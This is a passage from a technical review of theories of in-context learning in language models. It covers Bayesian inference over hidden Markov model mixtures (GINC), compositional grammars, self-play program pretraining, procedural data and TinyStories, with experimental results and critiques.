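In the right-hand column, adding demonstrations makes the model assign more probability to the wrong concept, but lengthening them helps. If each demonstration were twice as long and the second half were as informative as the first, it would be 9 times as likely under the true concept as under the wrong one. The multiplier would then be 9/4, and the model would favor the true concept despite the larger penalty from the joins.

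This example simplifies the theorem, which allows any number of concepts, works with averages over random demonstrations, and only bounds the cost of the joins. Its central requirement is called distinguishability. For every concept θ other than θ*:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that they give to an outcome, when the outcomes come from the first distribution. KLⱼ compares the prompt's distribution for the j-th token of an example with the one that θ would give. The left side is therefore the average evidence in one example against θ, and in the simple case above it corresponds to log 3. The right side corresponds to log 2 or log 4, and has two terms:

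ε_start = log(1/c₈)

ε_delim = 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃)

Here c₈ is a lower bound on the probability of any starting state under θ*. The probability of moving to a delimiter is at least c₁ under θ* and at most c₂ under the other concepts, while c₃ and c₄ bound the probability that a document starts with a delimiter. The first error is large if the examples in a prompt can start in states that rarely open a document, and the second is large if delimiters are much more likely under the other concepts than under θ*.

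By Theorem 1, if the condition holds, the model's most likely output converges to the correct most likely output as the number of demonstrations n goes to infinity. Its error rate is then as low as any predictor could achieve. Among other technical assumptions, the theorem requires θ* to give every transition nonzero probability, since otherwise a single unnatural join could rule out the true concept. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because both error terms are worst-case bounds and inference may well succeed when they exceed the evidence.

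If concepts vary continuously, some of them will be too close to θ* for the condition to hold. This has a limited effect, because a concept that the prompt cannot rule out must also give predictions similar to those of θ*. Xie and colleagues show that with unlimited demonstrations, the error above the optimum then falls roughly as O(1/k), where k is the length of each demonstration. They prove this for two settings, one where predictions change smoothly with the concept and another where the length of the test input varies.

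They also tested how demonstration length affects GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a task of predicting a passage's last word. With test passages of 200 to 300 characters, five demonstrations of the same length gave 69.8% accuracy. Five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7%, although they matched the test passages less well. Repeating the five short demonstrations to match the longer prompt's length gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but a gain of less than a point from longer demonstrations is weak evidence for a theory about unlimited demonstrations.

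### The GINC corpus

GINC implements the theory on a small scale. Each hidden state has two parts, an entity (such as Einstein) and a property (such as nationality). Ten entities and ten properties give 100 hidden states, and a 10-by-10 table assigns a token to each pair. One column holds the delimiter, a backslash, and the other 90 cells hold tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 short letter strings.

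At each step, the entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9, while the property usually changes. This imitates a passage that gives several facts about one person. The concept is the transition matrix for the properties, which determines the order in which they tend to appear. GINC has five equally likely concepts, and they share the same table and the same rule for changing entities.

The corpus contains 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens. Prompts have 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination of number and length. All demonstrations in a prompt start from the same property, with a random entity. In an example from the paper, the hidden Markov model starts at property 5 and entity 3, for which the table gives "l". It then moves to property 4 and keeps the same entity, which gives "aw". The third token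 is the output, and a backslash ends the demonstration. The correct answer for the test input is the most likely next token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score is possible.

Xie and colleagues trained transformers like GPT-2 on this corpus, as well as LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention. Both were more accurate with more demonstrations and with longer ones. With 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens, a four-layer transformer scored 60.2% with the vocabulary of 50, 67.4% with 100 and 92.8% with 150. Random guessing would score about 2% at best. A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer cells of the table share a token, so each token reveals more about the hidden state. A model that infers the right concept can still answer wrongly, because it also has to infer the current state.

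GINC models share other behavior with GPT-3: the order of the demonstrations affects their accuracy, a few demonstrations are sometimes worse than none, and larger transformers do better. These similarities were impressive for such a small corpus in 2021, and they make up much of the case for the view.

The curves also show in-context learning where the theorem can't guarantee it. With 100 hidden states, at least one has a starting probability of 1/100 or less, so ε_start alone is at least log 100. To meet the condition, a demonstration would have to provide evidence of more than 100 to 1 on average against every wrong concept, which is difficult with only three tokens. Xie and colleagues also note that their prompts may violate an assumption about how demonstrations start. GINC therefore suggests that inference can work outside the theorem's conditions.

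### Two changes that abolish the ability

To find out which feature of the corpus matters, Xie and colleagues changed the pretraining data of the four-layer transformer with the vocabulary of 50. When they used a single concept, accuracy no longer rose with the number of demonstrations. In-context learning also failed when they used random transitions, so that the data contained every possible transition between tokens but no consistent concepts.

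The single-concept result nearly follows from the theory, since a model that has only ever seen one concept has nothing to infer from a prompt. The run on random data is more informative. The joins in a prompt are rare transitions, and this run shows that a model can get plenty of practice with rare transitions and still fail to cope with them.

Xie and colleagues also removed the tendency of entities to persist from one token to the next, which did less damage than the first two changes. In-context learning still generally worked, though less well with the smallest vocabulary. In-context learning in GINC therefore depends on a rule that holds throughout a document and differs between documents, even if the document does not stay on one subject.

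These experiments show that a mixture of concepts can produce in-context learning and that, within GINC, the ability depends on that mixture. Real models may learn it differently, since ordinary text also has other structure, such as repeated phrases and nested clauses, and GINC was not designed to compare the effects of these structures.

### Larger mixtures of hidden Markov models

Five concepts are very few, and later researchers have built larger versions. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, generated GINC data with 10, 20 or 30 concepts, which they call topics. They varied the number of documents per topic from 20 to 100 and the document length from 1,280 to 10,240 tokens. Performance improved with more topics, more documents, longer documents and longer prompts. Because each added topic brought its own documents, it is hard to separate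 the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data. In-context learning failed again when they repeated the run with random transitions.

Their theory drops the assumption that text comes from a hidden Markov model and lets each token depend on all the tokens before it. It also allows topics that never occurred in training, provided that they come from the same distribution as the training topics. For K topics, N sequences per topic, sequences of length T and a prompt of length Tₚ, their bound on the expected error shrinks roughly as:

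1/√(K·Tₚ) + 1/√(K·N·T)

This makes the view less dependent on one artificial kind of text. But the bound describes how well a model predicts tokens in a prompt that is a normal sequence from its topic. It does not separately address prompts with unnatural joins between demonstrations, which were the hard case for Xie and colleagues.

Gong and colleagues also trained GPT2-large on real text from 20 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. More sequences per dataset led to faster training and better performance. A model trained on collections of tasks gets much more direct practice at in-context learning than one trained on web pages, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether hidden themes in ordinary documents are enough to produce it.

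Other corpora use many more hidden processes. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) describes a mixture of 8,192 randomly generated hidden Markov models, each with 128 hidden states, that share a vocabulary of only 16 tokens. With so few tokens, a single token is very weak evidence of which process produced it, so the transformer has to rely on longer patterns.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of hidden Markov models that share parts. Each model has 20 hidden states and 50 possible tokens. Its transitions combine one large cycle through all the states with groups of smaller cycles, and a few settings determine which cycles it uses and how fast and in which direction it moves through them. Other settings determine which tokens the states emit. The 512 possible transition matrices and 24 possible emission matrices give 12,288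 combinations.

They trained models on some combinations and tested them on others, and the models' predictions on the unseen combinations improved with more context. Models without standard attention did better than transformers here. It is not entirely clear how new the test processes were. The paper reports 60,000 training combinations and 13,728 held-out ones, together six times as many as its settings allow. If several combinations describe the same process, some test processes may have occurred in training.

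The shared parts are the more important difference from GINC. A model can store GINC's five transition matrices separately, but when thousands of processes are built from a few dozen parts, learning the parts takes less capacity than storing each process. Real documents are probably more like the second case, since a new kind of document usually reuses familiar vocabulary and sentence forms.

### How a transformer could carry out the inference

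Xie and colleagues describe what a perfect predictor would output, but not how a transformer would compute it. The direct calculation multiplies matrices one after another, and the number of multiplications grows with the number of demonstrations, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose a shortcut. Under assumptions that they adapted from Xie and colleagues, the Bayesian prediction approaches a weighted vote among the demonstrations:

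ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

This is kernel regression. K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the test input x is to the input of demonstration i, and the labels of demonstrations with similar inputs get more weight in the prediction. For the test review "A delight from start to finish", the label of "Warm and very funny" would get more weight than the label of "I walked out halfway". As the number of demonstrations grows, the gap between the kernel regression prediction and the Bayesian prediction shrinks to a remainder that is larger when the task's text differs more from typical pretraining text.

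An attention head could compute such a vote in one step, since it averages information from earlier positions according to relevance. Earlier layers would only have to represent inputs so that similar ones are easy to match. Han and colleagues looked for this in GPT-J on the film reviews of SST-2. When the model was about to answer, much of its attention to the demonstrations was on their labels. They then averaged the labels using the attention weights of single heads. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, the result matched the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time.

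This is suggestive, but the figure is for the best of several hundred heads, and with two labels about half of all answers would agree by chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the head produced the answer.

Han and colleagues admit two more serious problems. A weighted vote gives the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, although real models are sensitive to order. It also depends entirely on the demonstrations' labels, although random labels often do little harm. In the original theory of Xie and colleagues, inputs with wrong labels can still help to identify the concept, but under the kernel reading they only add wrong votes. Han and colleagues suggest that real models combine the vote with other cues in the text. That may be right, but those cues would then explain much of what researchers most want a testbed to reproduce.

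### Whether trained models match the Bayesian prediction

The theory assumes a language model that fits its training data exactly, and some of the original GINC models clearly did not. With the vocabulary of 50, the four-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.50 on new documents, compared with 1.33 for the larger ones. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer model on the same kind of corpus for 20 passes instead of 5, and it also reached 1.33. The four-layer model that Xie and colleagues used for their ablations was therefore undertrained. Better training would probably have raised its accuracy, but it could hardly have changed the single-concept result, and Gong and colleagues have since repeated the random-transition result.

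Arora and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations in the way that Bayesian inference predicts. They measured the probability that a model gives to the correct last token of the next demonstration, after n demonstrations. For a Bayesian learner with a set of possible tasks m, they derive:

probability after n demonstrations = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

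Here ρₘ is the prior probability of task m, Pₘ is the probability that task m assigns to a correct demonstration, and K (unrelated to the K in kernel regression) measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. As n grows, the task with the highest Pₘ dominates both sums, and the result approaches that Pₘ.

They fitted this formula and three others without a Bayesian basis to the curves of their GINC models. With the whole curve available, all four fitted about equally well, with normalized errors of around 0.027. The differences were larger when they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest:

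| Formula | Error on the remaining 95% |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 |

The fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five hidden Markov models, as they should be, since each supplied an equal share of the training data. This is better evidence than the quality of the fit, because the ordinary curves have no comparable parameter to check.

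The advantage did not carry over to released models. On seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the four formulas ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The more convincing check isn't possible either, because nobody knows the true prior of a released model. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian reading is compatible with the behavior of real models but do not claim to have proved it. They also say it is unclear how accurately GINC models real-world in-context learning.

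A more direct test compares a model's predictions with the Bayesian prediction at every token. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) built MetaHMM, a corpus generated by about 12,000 hidden Markov models assembled from shared parts. Its design lets a program compute the Bayesian prediction exactly. They trained transformers of four sizes on 200-token sequences and measured how far each model's prediction was from the Bayesian one at each position.

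At the very start of a sequence, the transformers matched the ideal, probably because they had memorized how often each token occurs there. They moved away from it a few tokens later, then slowly came closer again as the context grew. The gap was smaller for larger transformers but remained at every size. Training on more short sequences made no significant difference.

Gagnon and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity. Early in a sequence, thousands of processes are still plausible, and the ideal prediction must average over all of them. Later, only one or a few remain, and prediction is easier. Yet a transformer uses about the same amount of computation on each token. For small models, they got closer to the ideal prediction with a separate network that sampled several guesses about the hidden process and averaged the resulting predictions. For the largest model, this method did worse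 than the plain transformer.

How the loss weights positions also matters. Elmoznino and colleagues trained some models to predict only the second half of each sequence. With short contexts, these models did worse than models trained on every token, but the difference disappeared beyond 100 tokens. Real pretraining uses long documents, so only a small share of its predictions have very little context.

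This is a problem for the theory because its guarantee applies to unlimited demonstrations, while people mostly use a handful. The exact-fit assumption seems to be a good approximation when the context makes the task clear, and a worse one when several tasks are still plausible. The problem is somewhat less visible in GINC, where a model has to choose among only five concepts. Even there, models sometimes did worse with a few demonstrations than with none, which Gagnon and colleagues see as an example of the same problem.

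### Whether the prompt's concept must come from training

Xie and colleagues also assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family that generated the training documents. This holds by design in their main experiments, where every prompt uses one of the five training concepts. When they drew prompts from new concepts, in-context learning failed. Their theory predicts this, since Bayesian inference can't select a concept with zero prior probability.

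It is hard to say whether the assumption holds for real models. Nobody can list the concepts in a web corpus, so a supporter of the theory can explain any success by supposing that the corpus contained a suitable concept. Elmoznino and colleagues object to the Bayesian account on similar grounds. They argue that a trained model's prior is never observed, so an explanation that appeals to the right kind of prior could fit any result. GINC has an advantage here because its builders know exactly what the training family contains.

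Elmoznino and colleagues prefer an account based on compression. A model's summed next-token loss equals the length of a code that stores each token of a sequence using the model's prediction from the tokens before it. Training to minimize that length favors models that quickly find a simple explanation for whatever is in the context. Such a model could also handle a new task if the task has a simple explanation. As evidence, they cite Raventós and colleagues' finding that transformers trained on sufficiently diverse tasks behave as if their prior were much broader than the set of training tasks, which lets them adapt to new ones. A strict Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training tasks could not do this.

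The failure on new concepts may therefore have more to do with GINC's five concepts than with in-context learning in general. Xie and colleagues mention that a concept could have separate parts for meaning and form, with only some of the combinations present in the training data. A model that had learned general operations, such as copying or reordering, might then handle unseen combinations. GINC can't be used to test this idea because each of its concepts is a single matrix with no parts to recombine.

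## The view that richer artificial data can stand in for text

A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states, and each state depends only on the one before it. Language is less restricted, since sentences can contain other sentences and writers constantly apply the same constructions, such as lists and comparisons, to new material. Supporters of richer artificial data largely keep the idea that a model infers the process behind its context, but they want that process to come from an open-ended space of processes. Grammars, programs and procedural rules provide one, and they keep the experimenter in control because it is easy to delete one construction from a grammar and train again.

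Hahn and Goyal developed this view most fully in a March 2023 preprint. They derive in-context learning from the compositional structure of text, which combines a limited set of operations in many ways.

### A grammar with variables

In their formalism, a probabilistic grammar first builds a tree of operations. A second procedure turns the tree into text and passes objects between its branches, much as a program passes variables. One tree might correspond to this script:

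1. Pick several countries, and carry out steps 2 to 4 for each country x.
2. Write x.
3. Find the y that is the capital of x.
4. Write y.

Applying the operation "capital" to a series of countries could produce "France Paris Japan Tokyo Kenya Nairobi". Replacing "capital" with "largest city" gives a new kind of document from mostly familiar parts. An ordinary context-free grammar expands each branch independently, so it has no general way to apply one operation to a series of different objects.

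A few-shot prompt looks like the output of such a loop. It could also be a coincidence, a random string that happens to pair countries with capitals, but a predictor trained on compositional text should find the loop much more probable. Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. Suppose that an ideal predictor answers prompts with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 demonstrations of a function. On average over the choice of inputs:

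total number of wrong answers ≤ a constant × (Rₙ + D)

D is the function's description length, the number of nodes in the tree that expresses it. Rₙ measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation n times than to use it once. If the grammar has a loop, Rₙ can stay constant as n grows, so the error rate must fall toward zero.

The reasoning is easier to see in a simplified form. Let w be the probability that the predictor initially gives to the correct explanation of the prompt. Its total loss on the answers is then at most log(1/w) on average. Whenever its top answer is wrong, the correct answer had a probability of at most ½, which costs at least log 2. Therefore:

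number of errors ≤ log(1/w) / log 2

If w is one in a million, the predictor makes at most about 20 errors, however long the prompt is. A function with a longer description has a smaller w, so it may take more demonstrations to learn.

Unlike the theorem of Xie and colleagues, this one covers any function that the grammar can express. However, its bound applies to an ideal predictor with unlimited data, and the constant in the bound depends on the grammar, so the bound may be useless for a small world with few objects.

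A second theorem covers chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations include intermediate steps. If a task applies one function and then another, writing the intermediate result before the answer lets the model handle each function separately, and the error in each step depends on the description of only one of them. Writing the intermediate result after the answer has no such benefit, because the model must apply both functions at once to produce the answer.

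### The corpus and the test tasks

To test the theory, Hahn and Goyal built a world of 30 objects, each represented by one token, and 10 random functions from objects to objects. They generated four corpora of 500 million tokens from this world and trained transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters. They produced the compositional corpus from random scripts with four kinds of instruction: loop over 10 random objects, introduce an object related to an earlier one, write an object, and choose between branches with if-then-else.

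The simplest test task is to apply a function, given demonstrations of the form x, f(x). Other tasks are to apply the inverse, or to find the object that links two given objects through a pair of functions. In "composed" tasks, the model must apply two functions in one step, without writing the intermediate result. In "binary" tasks, it must identify which of two relations holds between two objects, with arbitrary tokens as labels. The separator between demonstrations is a random object, so the model must also work out the prompt's format.

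The largest models, with 14 demonstrations, did as follows:

| Training corpus | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists of pairs x, f(x) | Solved only the task of applying a function |
| Mixture of five HMMs, adapted from GINC | Failed the tasks |
| A new HMM for every document | Above chance on tasks without hidden steps, but not on composed or binary tasks |
| Compositional scripts | Above chance on every group, near-perfect on the simplest tasks |

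The failure of the five-HMM corpus doesn't contradict the original GINC results, because these tasks are further from the training data than GINC's prompts were. The third corpus is more of a problem for the argument because it produced some in-context learning without unbounded nesting. Variety between documents therefore explains part of the improvement, as in the larger HMM mixtures of Gong and colleagues.

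Hahn and Goyal then removed one kind of instruction at a time and trained 21-million-parameter models on the resulting corpora. In-context learning disappeared when they removed either loops or the instruction that introduces related objects. Removing if-then-else had no discernible effect, even on tasks whose definitions contain an "or". So the corpus needs a way to relate objects to each other and a way to repeat that relation, rather than richness in general.

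A loop can write out a ready-made few-shot prompt, in which case the model would be trained directly for in-context learning. To test this, Hahn and Goyal deleted every document that contained a valid test prompt with at least four demonstrations. This removed fewer than 0.02% of the documents, and accuracy across tasks stayed highly correlated with the original results, so these ready-made prompts don't explain the results. But documents full of loops are still far more repetitive than most web pages, which probably makes in-context learning easier to acquire.

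The models also behaved as the theory predicts in other ways. Tasks with longer definitions needed more demonstrations. Adding functions to the world made the tasks harder, but adding objects did not. Accuracy on many tasks stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, although the training loss fell smoothly throughout.

Two of the functions never appeared in the same script. This hardly affected most tasks that needed both, and performance dropped significantly only on some of the most complex ones. But even the largest model failed to apply one of these functions to the output of the other in a single step, although the smallest could do it when the intermediate result was written first.

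In the 21-million-parameter model, a head in the top layer attended to earlier tokens that the same line of the script had produced. The head resembles an induction head, except that it matches positions by their role in the document rather than by a repeated token. When Hahn and Goyal forced the top-layer heads to attend only to earlier tokens produced by the same line, the model's predictions improved.

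### Self-play pretraining

Someone designing a grammar has to decide in advance which structures matter. Cowsik and colleagues leave this decision to a generator model, which writes short programs. A computer runs the programs, and a learner model predicts the bytes they output. Both models are transformers that start from random weights, and neither trains on natural data.

The programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a tape of memory cells, change a cell by one, repeat a block, and read or write a byte. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common patterns. One program that the generator found is:

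> +[.++]

The first "+" raises the current cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat their contents while the cell isn't 0. Each pass writes the cell's value (".") and then adds 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Programs can also read random bytes, so one program can produce many different sequences.

The generator trains by reinforcement learning, and the difficult part is choosing its reward. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would favor random noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead use:

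reward = | ⟨ ∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now) ⟩ |

∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's loss on the output y, which points in the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights from halfway through the training so far. P rescales each weight as the optimizer does. The reward is high for sequences that extend what the learner has recently been learning. It is low for sequences the learner has mastered, because their gradient is close to zero, and for noise, because its gradient has little to do with the direction in which the learner's weights have been moving.

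In each round, the learner trains on new programs, replayed old ones and slightly altered versions of successful ones. By round 512 the generator had produced programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language.

They tested in-context learning on six tasks: reversing a string, simulating a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed), associative recall, and finding the sum, maximum or minimum of some bytes. In associative recall, the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model must give the value for a repeated key. With enough demonstrations, self-play models reached almost 100% on the first three tasks and improved on the arithmetic ones. All the models in the paper have fewer than 25 million parameters.

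On the sum task, as the prompt grew, the model first predicted bytes that are common in general, then copied bytes from the prompt, and then its predictions became very uncertain. After about four demonstrations it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and by eight it was getting the upper half right too. This looks like task learning, though the model's training programs may have included addition, in which case it only needed to recognize the task.

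Two comparison models did much worse. One trained on programs drawn at random and showed little in-context learning. The other, trained on strings from random context-free grammars, did well on associative recall but was weak on the other five tasks. Hahn and Goyal's theory suggests this is because context-free grammars can't in general repeat one operation on different objects.

However, the comparison puts the grammars at some disadvantage. Every demonstration in the tests starts with the byte 0, which never appears in the grammar corpus. Each training sequence also used at most 16 different bytes, while the tests draw on nearly all 256. The success on associative recall shows that the unfamiliar byte didn't disable the model, but it may have lowered the other scores.

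A program that repeatedly reads a random byte, writes it, and then writes some function of it would produce a list of demonstrations. Cowsik and colleagues do not report a run without such sequences, so it is unclear how much of their learner's ability comes from training on prompt-like data.

### Adding artificial data to real text

If artificial data teach the same abilities as text, adding some to a real corpus might help a language model learn from its prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with a method called Bi-Induct. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, a repetition that an induction head can predict. Other versions reversed the second half or mixed the two kinds of snippet. At the start of training, a natural passage had a 50% chance of following a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by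 the end.

The Bi-Induct experiments used models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a large public text corpus, with equal compute for every version. With the snippets, induction heads formed about three layers closer to the input in the 0.13-billion-parameter model and about two layers closer in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Few-shot scores hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct version of the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 23.9, compared with 23.6 for the model trained only on text. On 19 simple tasks such as capitalizing a word, with ten demonstrations each, the versions were comparable at the smaller sizes, but the text-only model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

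Sabry and Belz also disabled the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simple tasks:

| Model size | Text only | With forward-copy snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% |

The text-only models depended more on these heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism easier to detect without making the model rely on it. The figures for the smallest model are noisy, since disabling random heads raised the text-only version's accuracy by 17%.

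Their result is a useful warning, but it has limits. Benchmark averages of 22 to 24 make an improvement hard to detect. At 1 billion parameters, the text-only model had the earlier and stronger peaks of induction activity, so that comparison doesn't test whether strengthening induction heads helps. Copying random tokens is also a very narrow exercise compared with the scripts of Hahn and Goyal.

Procedural pretraining puts artificial data before the text instead of mixing it in. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on data generated by simple rules, such as balancing brackets, copying, and removing duplicates, and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Different rules helped with different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026)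 extended the method to language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

A very small amount of procedural data reduced the amount of text needed. After training on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a small model needed only 55% of the tokens from C4, a corpus of web text, to match the loss of ordinary training on C4. A 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 66% after 82 million procedural tokens. When Jiang and colleagues kept the full amount of text, the larger model's perplexity (a measure based on the loss, where lower is better) fell from 28.8 to 27.3.

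### Lower loss and better in-context learning

These gains are mostly in language-modeling loss, which is not the same as in-context learning. The self-play experiments show the difference most clearly. The model trained on random grammars predicted text and code better than the self-play model but did much worse on most of the in-context tasks. Bi-Induct gives a milder example, in which the snippets raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 16.0 to at least 17.9 but left its few-shot scores about the same.

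The most striking result in *Procedural Pretraining* comes from a retrieval task in which a model sees 30 key-value pairs and must return the value of one key. Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer model on this task for 10,000 steps. Accuracy was 11% without procedural pretraining and 98% when the model had first been trained on nested brackets. The brackets made retrieval easier to learn through weight updates. This is different from enabling the model to pick up a new task from a prompt, although the result looks like in-context learning.

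There is little direct few-shot evidence. Given three demonstrations, a 124-million-parameter code model with procedural pretraining solved some problems from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. A version without this pretraining solved none in up to 80 attempts. Without a zero-shot comparison, we can't tell whether the first model used the demonstrations better or was just better at programming.

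Jiang and colleagues also tested which pretrained layers carry the benefit by keeping some of them and resetting the rest before training on text. For natural language, keeping the feed-forward networks worked better than keeping the attention layers, while for pure code the reverse was true. Since only attention moves information between positions, the gain on natural language probably doesn't come mainly from better use of context.

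### Whether useful data are a faithful model

The main objection to this view is that artificial data can help a language model without resembling the text it is trained on. In the experiments of Shinnick and colleagues, some procedural data prepared a transformer for multiplication better than OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, did, but this does not show that the data resembles web text. Artificial data may only give training a better starting point, and a model could then acquire in-context learning from text in a quite different way than it does from artificial data.

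Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that their corpus differs from language in an important way. Their scripts repeat structure within a document, but the documents share no vocabulary conventions or grammar, whereas real text repeats much of its structure across documents. A model of English can therefore learn in advance what a list or a question looks like, while their models must infer each document's structure almost from nothing.

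Defenders of this view can reply that their argument doesn't depend on the corpus being useful for training language models. The theorem covers a broad class of grammars, including more realistic ones, and the corpus is only a minimal example. A stand-in that leaves out most of language also makes causes easier to find, as the experiments with deleted instructions show.

They also tested some predictions on a released model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The tasks were operations on ten-letter strings, such as reversing the string or swapping its first and last letters. Almost none of the possible strings could have been in the training data. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and rose sooner on tasks with shorter definitions. For composed operations, writing the intermediate string before the answer helped more than writing it afterwards.

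This is better evidence of faithfulness than any reduction in loss, but it doesn't single out their explanation. Most theories predict that more demonstrations help, and two easy steps should be easier than one hard step on almost any account. The effect of description length is more distinctive, though it comes from artificial string tasks in one model. The deleted-instruction experiments suggest a more direct test. Researchers could remove passages that apply one operation to a series of things, such as lists and parallel sentences, from a real corpus and check whether this harms few-shot learning more than removing an equal amount of other text.

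## The view that simple real sentences are needed: TinyStories and child-scale corpora

Hahn and Goyal's scripts have loops and variables but no English. Other researchers keep the English and simplify everything else, especially the vocabulary and the range of subjects. Eldan and Li suspect that small models do badly on ordinary text because it covers so much. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store a great many facts while it learns the language, and models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, can rarely produce more than a few words of coherent English. A small model might be able to master a corpus with ordinary grammar but only a small child's knowledge of the world, and it could then behave much like a large model.

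Such a corpus would have advantages for studying in-context learning. Its words have meanings, so an experimenter could run the flipped-label test, which is impossible with GINC's meaningless tokens. Stories also aren't lists of demonstrations, so any few-shot ability would have emerged from ordinary prediction. The models that Eldan and Li discuss in most detail take at most 30 hours to train on one GPU, so researchers can change the data and retrain many times.

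### How Eldan and Li made TinyStories

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, each two or three paragraphs long. If asked simply for children's stories, these models produce very repetitive ones, even at settings that make their output more random. Eldan and Li forced variety as follows:

1. They collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know, sorted into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
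2. For each story, they drew one word of each kind at random.
3. They also drew a random set of features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral.
4. They asked for a short story in very simple language that used the three words and had those features.

In one case, GPT-3.5 had to write a story that used the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and included dialogue and a bad ending. It wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house, and then the roof falls in during a thunderstorm.

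An experimenter can change the corpus by changing the prompt, for example by asking for stories without dialogue. This gives less control than a grammar does, because nobody knows the rules by which GPT-4 writes a story. The sentences are also "real" only in a limited sense, since the models that wrote them could already learn in context.

A variant called TinyStories-Instruct puts a random selection of instructions before each story, drawn from four kinds: words to include, a sentence to include, a list of features, and a one- or two-line summary. A model trained on this variant can write a story that follows such instructions, which is a kind of zero-shot prompting. But every training document has the same layout as the test, so the model is trained directly for this in-context learning, as in the toy regression task.

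### What very small models learn from the stories

Most of the models had between 1 and 35 million parameters, and the largest had about 80 million. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story beginnings by hand, and each model completed each one ten times. GPT-4 then graded the completions out of 10, as a teacher would grade a pupil's work. In the table, width is the length of the vector that represents each token.

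| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.84 | 4.75 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.25 | 6.02 | 7.20 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The comparison with GPT-2 is biased toward the small models, because they trained only on such stories and GPT-4 was grading a style it had helped create. But the difference in consistency is large, and the sample completions also show it.

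The grades also show that some abilities need larger models than others. Fairly small models mastered grammar, consistency took a larger model, and even the largest fell well short of GPT-4 in creativity. Factual knowledge depended more on width, and keeping track of the story more on the number of layers. *Regional Tiny Stories* (Patil, Inamdar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, with GPT-4o as the grader. Basic grammar appeared in models with 4 to 10 million parameters, but a good grasp of context appeared only at 41 million or more.

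Researchers have since used TinyStories as a substitute for general language modeling that takes less compute. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 models on the corpus to study neural collapse, a pattern in which a classifier's internal representations of each class shrink toward a single point. The models moved toward this pattern as size and training increased. The corpus can therefore support controlled studies of scale, though this result does not bear directly on few-shot prompting.

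### Three abilities with one name

Papers on small models use "in-context learning" for at least three abilities: using earlier text to predict later text, copying a pattern from earlier in the text, and solving a task from demonstrations. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another.

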